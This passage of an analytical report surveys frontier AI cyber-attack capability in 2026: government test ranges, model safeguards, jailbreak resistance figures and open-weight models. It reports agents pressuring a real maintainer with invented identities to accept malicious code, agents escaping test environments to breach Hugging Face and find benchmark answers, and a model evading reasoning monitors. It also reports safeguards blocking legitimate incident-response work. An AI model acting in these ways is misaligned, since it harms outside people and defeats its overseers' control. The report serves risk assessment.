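A simplified calculation shows the difference that extra tries can make in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing a step on each try.

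| Tries allowed per step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 5 | 97% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% |

Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill may fail no matter how many times it tries. This may be why weaker models gain less from a larger budget. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately more, which matches the results of ExploitGym's longer runs.

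A low cap therefore underestimates what an attacker with money to spend could get from a model. In a later study, AISI found that raising the cap changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress by estimating each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an estimated 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes. These estimates come from short, self-contained tasks rather than the simulated networks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new ones.

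In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the estimated annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI did not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

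The direction of the trend is better established than its exact rate. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using results from tests run by METR, a research non-profit.

The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. AISI timed human experts on somewhat more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The tasks had become too easy to show the models' limits.

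### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes results on the hardest range so far, Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

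Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The agents started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details for it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

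AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted weak path for models to find. Zero Energy did not, so nobody knew in advance whether a way in existed. The models could not have memorised a solution, because AISI built the range after April and without a planned solution.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
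| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would put the model's success rate at 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at 74%, well above the success rates recorded in the spring.

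The newer model's median cost was also about 60% lower than its predecessor's. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover only the use of the model, not building the range or the software that ran the agents.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on the much easier ranges in the spring, so a larger computing budget does not explain the result.

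AISI had to disable the models' safeguards for the tests, but it gave the agents no instructions beyond the goal. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is further evidence that models can work out an attack themselves, but it does not show that any of their methods were new to human experts.

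AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

### What made Zero Energy easier

The agents started with more access than AISI intended because the range's router was misconfigured. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outer edge of the network. The success rates therefore apply to an easier attack than the one AISI had designed, though real networks contain mistakes too, and an attacker might well find a similar shortcut.

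AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they worked poorly in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, like those of an organisation a few months behind on patching. Given the median patching time in Verizon's study, many organisations would already have fixed at least some of the flaws these machines still had.

Other differences from a real company could make the attack easier or harder. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services for logins and security. It also had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that often let attackers in. An ordinary company without Zero Energy's protections might therefore be easier to attack, even though its network is larger and more complicated.

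The tests may also underestimate what an attacker could do with these models. According to AISI, the models might have done better with an improved harness, more computing power or human guidance. The tests did not cover how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Cheating and an attack on real people

In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. As with the benchmarks, a score can therefore overstate a model's skill at the intended task. Zero Energy partly avoids this problem because it has no intended route for a model to depart from.

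A more serious failure followed on 28 July. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations on the internet. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Mistakes in the test's configuration had led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but in other runs the agents had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI said that live monitoring, which it planned to introduce, would have revealed the behaviour sooner.

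The incident was not unusual, as models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Newer models do not necessarily behave better. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never pursued the forbidden targets in OpenAI's own test, but in AISI's simulations it attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Testers therefore have to isolate their simulated networks more strictly, which can make the tests less like the open internet.

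### From simulated networks to defended ones

A successful run on a range shows that an agent can decide where to go next, remember what it has learned over many hours and find another route when one fails. A working exploit does not show these abilities, and Anthropic's Firefox and Windows experiments did not test them.

However, a successful run is less specific evidence about exploit writing, because an attacker can also move through a network with stolen passwords or by taking advantage of careless settings. Martin notes that in most of that summer's incidents, models got into real systems by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A company that patched every flaw could still be vulnerable to an agent that used these methods.

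The largest uncertainty is whether the attacks would succeed against defenders who respond. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system to investigate alerts. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours. That might give a watchful team time to notice the attack and cut off the affected machines, but a team that checked its alerts only the next morning might be too late.

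Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that GPT-6 Astra is weaker at avoiding detection than at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular considered the model a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two results may reflect different standards of defence.

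The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results without waiting for tests against active defenders. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organisations that progress in AI has changed the risks they face. By late September, according to Martin, observers had not seen a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software patches. This is only limited reassurance, because GPT-6.2 Astra had not yet been released and attackers may need time to adopt new tools.

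AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. These ranges could measure how often an agent reaches its goal before defenders stop it, which Zero Energy could not.

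## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the measured strength of its safeguards

AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so those results show only what the model can do without them. OpenAI has also published tests of the safeguards. Astra is therefore one of the few models with evidence of both a dangerous ability and how well the developer contains it.

### The Critical threshold

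OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- The model can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

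On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened, or well-protected, systems without a person guiding each step, which closely matches the first condition.

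### Astra's exploits

OpenAI's main evidence comes from long tests on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. The company's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could search the web and delegate tasks to up to 64 other agents.

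In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and escaped the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a file containing a web page, the exploit could run commands on the computer. This attack was more complete than those in Anthropic's spring experiments on Firefox, which had left out the sandbox.

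In the operating-system test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI wrote in its 1 September announcement that the model had combined several flaws, but the system card describes an exploit that needed only one.

These results do not quite prove the first condition, which requires exploits in many critical systems. OpenAI describes complete attacks on two and does not report how many attempts failed. It also withheld the products' names to protect users who may not have a patch yet, so outsiders will find the results hard to check.

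Two other tests partly fill the gap. While attempting OpenAI's newer V8 benchmark, Astra found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and used them in its exploits. It could not have read about these flaws in training, so the exploits are better evidence of its ability than its perfect score on ExploitBench. In another test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software resembling those in OpenAI's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. Nearly all the flaws in this test were also zero-days. However, OpenAI surrounds this software with further security barriers.

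### Irregular's tests and the meaning of "hardened"

Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. The challenges had no planted flaws or prepared solutions, so a model sometimes had to find a zero-day to succeed.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
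| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Astra's successes included an exploit for a widely used database, which would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox for that challenge.

Irregular's difficulty ratings were not very accurate, since Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Seven elite challenges are too few to establish that Astra can't solve such tasks. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be 0% to 41%.

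Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a browser and an operating system that OpenAI describes as hardened. These findings conflict only if both organisations mean the same thing by "hardened", and neither defines it. OpenAI seems to mean software with the protections its maker normally supplies, since the experts in the browser test were not satisfied until Astra had compromised the official release. Irregular's use of "fully" suggests a stricter standard, but Irregular does not specify which protections a target must have.

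The test conditions also differed. Astra worked on the browser for 41 hours in total, with web access and many helpers, whereas Irregular gave it no access to the public internet and does not report a time limit. Astra might therefore have failed against some of Irregular's targets because it lacked time or information.

Under a strict definition of "hardened", Irregular's finding counts against the Critical rating, because both of OpenAI's conditions use the word. The finding is less relevant to the practical danger, because most people use browsers with the standard protections, and OpenAI's test suggests that those were not enough.

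### How often Astra refuses

OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop anyone outside its trusted-access programme from getting help with complex exploits like these. The first layer is refusal training. OpenAI turned off the production classifiers and tested this training against a fixed set of jailbreak attempts written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreak attempts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%).

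The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to find jailbreaks that worked on earlier GPT models. Half of the attempts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra is unlikely to have scored highly only because it learned to recognise one attacker's methods.

Cyber was still Astra's weakest category, though it had been GPT-5.6 Sol's strongest. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the attacks in the biology and violence categories. The dual-use problem may explain Astra's weaker result in cyber, since a model that refuses more attackers will tend to refuse more defenders too.

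Refusal training seems to have improved more against jailbreaks than against open requests. When asked openly, Astra with standard access completed 7.4% of tasks that involved simulating an attack on a system. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already completed only 8%.

### What an 8.5% failure rate means

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the attempts succeeded. An attacker can try more than once. If 20 attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.915^20, or about 17%. The chance of at least one success would be:

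1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

| Attempts | At least one success against GPT-6 Astra | At least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83% | More than 99.9% |

On the same assumptions, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but it would only delay a persistent attacker.

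The 83% figure does not estimate how often real attackers succeed, partly because their attempts are correlated. Someone who tries 20 versions of the same trick may fail every time because Astra detects it. In the extreme case, where each attacker's method either always works or never does, the chance of success would stay at 8.5% regardless of the number of attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the calculation suggests.

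OpenAI tried to measure the strength of Astra's safeguards using attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. It counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no harmful help in any attempt, and it notes that the test becomes particularly difficult to pass when the attacker has many attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors.

A real attacker also has to get past the other layers. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier caught 90% of the harmful answers that Astra failed to refuse. Only 0.85% of attempts would then succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would fall to about 16%. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, but they may not, because a trick that gets an input past the model could also get it past the classifier. For biology, OpenAI trains the two separately to make this less likely.

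OpenAI may also restrict the account before the twentieth attempt. A successful jailbreak may produce only one harmful answer, but the browser exploit took Astra many hours, so an attacker would need the safeguards to keep failing for much of that time.

### Attacks on the whole set of safeguards

Tests that include the classifiers are more informative about the public service. The classifiers are supposed to stop ordinary users from searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale and from developing exploits that combine several flaws. OpenAI reports that the model that reviews suspicious conversations performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5, so this part of the system has apparently improved less than refusal training.

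OpenAI first tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, against Astra with its safeguards in place. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. But when OpenAI's testers searched for new methods, they found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI introduced measures against these jailbreaks and continues to test those measures.

One part of the search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent AI chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. Most attackers could not afford this much computing and lack the inside information that many of the testers had, but they need to find only one method that OpenAI has missed.

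Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model capable enough to be useful, and none of the companies found one. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not name the companies or report how long they spent. OpenAI's own searches had found new jailbreaks, so the companies' failure to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

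### Watching accounts and agents

OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. If it considers an account high-risk, it can make Astra refuse most dual-use cyber requests, including many that the model would normally accept. OpenAI publishes no figures on how many attackers this monitoring catches or how quickly, so its strength is much harder to judge than that of refusal training.

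Astra also has a monitor that looks for harmful actions the user did not ask for. It reads the agent's actions and private reasoning, and can pause or end a task. But it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some tasks that developers run through OpenAI's API.

Monitoring the model's reasoning is becoming less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, but this finding is harder to trust because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

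### Two outside measurements

Independent researchers have measured safeguards on other models. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, on the stages of an attack against vulnerable web applications. The models explicitly refused in only 6 of the 648 runs (0.93%) that asked them to write or revise an exploit. Three of the six refusals came from Claude 3.7.

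The older models rarely refused to write an exploit, but on average only about 26% of the exploits they wrote worked. The researchers used straightforward instructions and did not try to defeat the safeguards, so their 0.93% refusal rate measures something different from Astra's 91.5%, which reflects its resistance to jailbreaks. Comparing the two rates therefore cannot show how much safeguards have improved.

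In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered harmful requests almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that an expert needed ten minutes to find a working jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find, so the improvement for cyber misuse was probably smaller.

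AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended mainly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer, and we can infer little about other companies' models from Astra's results. Those results came nine months after AISI's report, so the report cannot show whether AISI's experts could have broken Astra's safeguards.

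Seven hours is a long time for a casual user, but a working browser exploit is valuable enough to a criminal group or an intelligence agency to justify spending even a day defeating a safeguard. Such a safeguard would mainly exclude less skilled people and give the developer more time to notice the attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards. Astra was not involved. OpenAI reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment and were looking for material to help them solve ExploitGym. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

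Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials for its services. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. It announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity by agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it.

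OpenAI's claim that its public safeguards would have prevented the incident is plausible, since its default filters stopped GPT-5.5 from completing any ExploitGym tasks when Wang and colleagues tested it. But if the filters had blocked the benchmark, the agents would have had no reason to look for its solutions. The claim therefore does not show that the safeguards would have stopped an agent that went beyond its instructions while doing permitted work.

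OpenAI's claim also varies in strength. In a heading in its technical report, the company says only that the safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe, not that they would have stopped it in time. Outside researchers did not settle the matter either. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the agents had behaved.

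Safeguards on a public product also give no protection when a developer turns them off for its own tests. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. It now monitors every internal use of Astra that involves tools, and the system can alert staff able to stop the work.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

Stronger safeguards interrupt more legitimate work. In its announcement, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may slow or stop long-running tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for developers using the API, the task stops.

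The clearest outside measurement of how often Astra's safeguards block harmless requests concerns biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol. That share could be higher for cybersecurity, where so many requests are dual-use.

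Hugging Face's experience during the July attack illustrates this. According to The Stack, Hugging Face's security team had to submit large amounts of text containing real attack commands, and the model providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, where no provider could block the work. This happened before Astra's release, so it is not evidence about Astra's safeguards.

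## Open-weight models, which run outside the developer's controls

An attacker who downloads GLM 5.2 can use it as freely as Hugging Face's defenders did. OpenAI's safeguards reduce misuse of its own models, but their effect on overall misuse depends on how capable the freely available alternatives are.

### What disappears with the download

A developer that hosts a model can improve its safeguards when someone finds a new jailbreak, or withdraw the model. It can do neither for a downloaded copy, which also lacks the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans. People who have the weights can often undo the refusal training too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent, because people can keep and redistribute their copies.

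Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could respond by adding a monitor to its own service, but not to copies that people had downloaded. It released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but a licence cannot prevent a criminal from running the model.

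Size still limits who can run the strongest of these models. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most users therefore have to rent servers or pay a hosting company, which could monitor their use, though the developer cannot make every host do so.

### Four to seven months behind

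In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each open-weight model, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

The first comparison used 70 short tasks, eight of them at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

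The open-weight models did less well on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM 5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM 5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

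The lag seems to have narrowed, since it was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that GLM 5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would reproduce the jump made by those two newer closed models.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with V4-Pro, though extra attempts do not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

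### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the weights. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 76.2% figure below comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), which notes that the institutes did not name the American models.

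| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models, average | 76.2% | 28.5 |

K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so its score came entirely from partial progress. The leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. If the flaws were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for K3's success rate would be 0% to 9%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

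K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. That five-month gap is consistent with AISI's estimate of the lag.

The institutes disabled the US models' safeguards to compare the models' abilities, but an ordinary attacker would face those safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks, whereas OpenAI's default filters had stopped GPT-5.5 from completing any ExploitGym task. Someone who openly asks for an exploit may therefore get more help from K3 than from a much stronger closed model.

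The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability only on ExploitBench. Separate tests by Irregular are consistent with the institutes' findings. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable than GLM 5.2 over long sessions, partly because it recovered better from failed approaches. However, K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest challenges.

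### Written exploits from 17 models

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 open-weight and closed models on the simpler task of writing exploits from public information about known flaws. Of the 68 flaws tested, 46 allowed remote code execution and 22 exposed files outside the permitted folder.

GPT-5.2 graded each exploit out of 26 points on eight criteria by comparing it with a published exploit for the same flaw. Nobody ran the exploits. The table gives average scores for five of the models on the remote-code-execution flaws. The last column adds the scores for whether the exploit targets the right flaw and whether someone else could reproduce the result, the two criteria most relevant to whether it would work.

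| Model | Weights | Total (of 26) | Targeting and reproducibility (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | 16.96 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 16.12 | 5.64 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 14.54 | 5.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 14.37 | 5.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 13.04 | 4.27 |

Kimi-K2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in total but not in the last column. Seven of the 26 points reward documentation and precautions against accidental damage, which matter little to an attacker. The judge, GPT-5.2, may also have favoured the two top scorers, since OpenAI made all three models. All the flaws had published exploits, some of which may have been in the models' training data.

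Some closed models refused often in early tests, but the scores exclude refusals. The scores therefore compare the quality of the exploits that models wrote, not how easily a user could get one. The study is reasonable evidence that the best open-weight models can draft exploits about as well as some closed ones, but weak evidence about whether they can produce working ones, which usually take many rounds of testing and correction.

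### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safeguards outside the model no longer apply once someone downloads it, but a developer can still try to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, publishing the weights in November. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's performance on particular kinds of work.

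*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's report that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

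It then measured the effect using its own test, which covered recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and kept the software's defences on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
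| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Even that effect is uncertain. The four scores correspond exactly to 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks out of 21, so the test may contain only 21 tasks. In that case, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals would be 70% to 99% without the removal and 58% to 95% with it. The improvement over K3, from seven tasks to 17, would still be too large to explain by chance.

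The most likely reason for the small effect is that exploit writing draws heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and debugging. Carlini and colleagues had attributed Mythos Preview's ability to general improvements in such skills. Moonshot's result supports their explanation, because the released model improved greatly without the security material. However, K3.1 Pro was built on K3 and may retain what K3 had learned about security. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a developer filtered out such material from the start of training.

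Removing more data might lower the score further, but would probably also make the model worse at fixing vulnerabilities. It is also unclear how long the effect would last once others can retrain the model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training). Protein models differ from language models, so this finding may not apply to them.

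Outside tests confirm that the released version can still carry out capable attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

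Ten attempts are enough to show that K3.1 Pro can sometimes complete such an attack, but too few to rank the two models. Each success cost about $42. The model did not refuse any requests, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. AISI tested only the released version, so its results do not show whether the data removal affected the model's performance in network attacks.

### Do open weights make access controls temporary?

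Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users, which delayed wider access to similar ability but did not prevent it. About five months after Mythos 5's release, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on AISI's networks.

De Gregorio argued in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (May 2025) that open-weight models let a wider range of people automate attacks, and that existing regulation was not ready for them. Models were much weaker then, so his argument is stronger now.

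Moonshot says it does not want open weights to push cyber capability beyond what already exists, and it reports that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models are harder to misuse, because their public versions have safeguards that block much of this work, so a weaker open-weight model can still increase what an unvetted person can do.

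By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro, so an attacker deterred by Moonshot's precautions could use DeepSeek's model instead. Precautions by one developer therefore achieve little unless its competitors take them too.

Defenders benefit from open weights too. AISI notes that they can keep confidential code on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or become unavailable. Moonshot says open models can also help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face's experience during the July attack shows these benefits in practice. Trusted-access programmes could meet some of this need, but only for organisations vetted before an emergency.

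The lag also gives defenders with early access to the strongest closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview. This helps most with flaws that already exist, and much less with future N-days. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC also expects open-weight models to match the strongest current closed models in 2027.

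Another reply is that benchmark scores are not the same as harm. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so three successes in ten should not be taken as the chance of breaking into a real company. The lack of defenders is a weaker reason to dismiss the exploits themselves. In Epoch AI's tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 compromised complete releases of Firefox, including the sandbox, before the fixes had reached users.

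## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run programs, to break into companies and government agencies. Claude was running behind Anthropic's safeguards, unlike a model that attackers download and run themselves. Anthropic's account is hard to check because nearly all the public evidence comes from the company itself.

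### Targets and attribution

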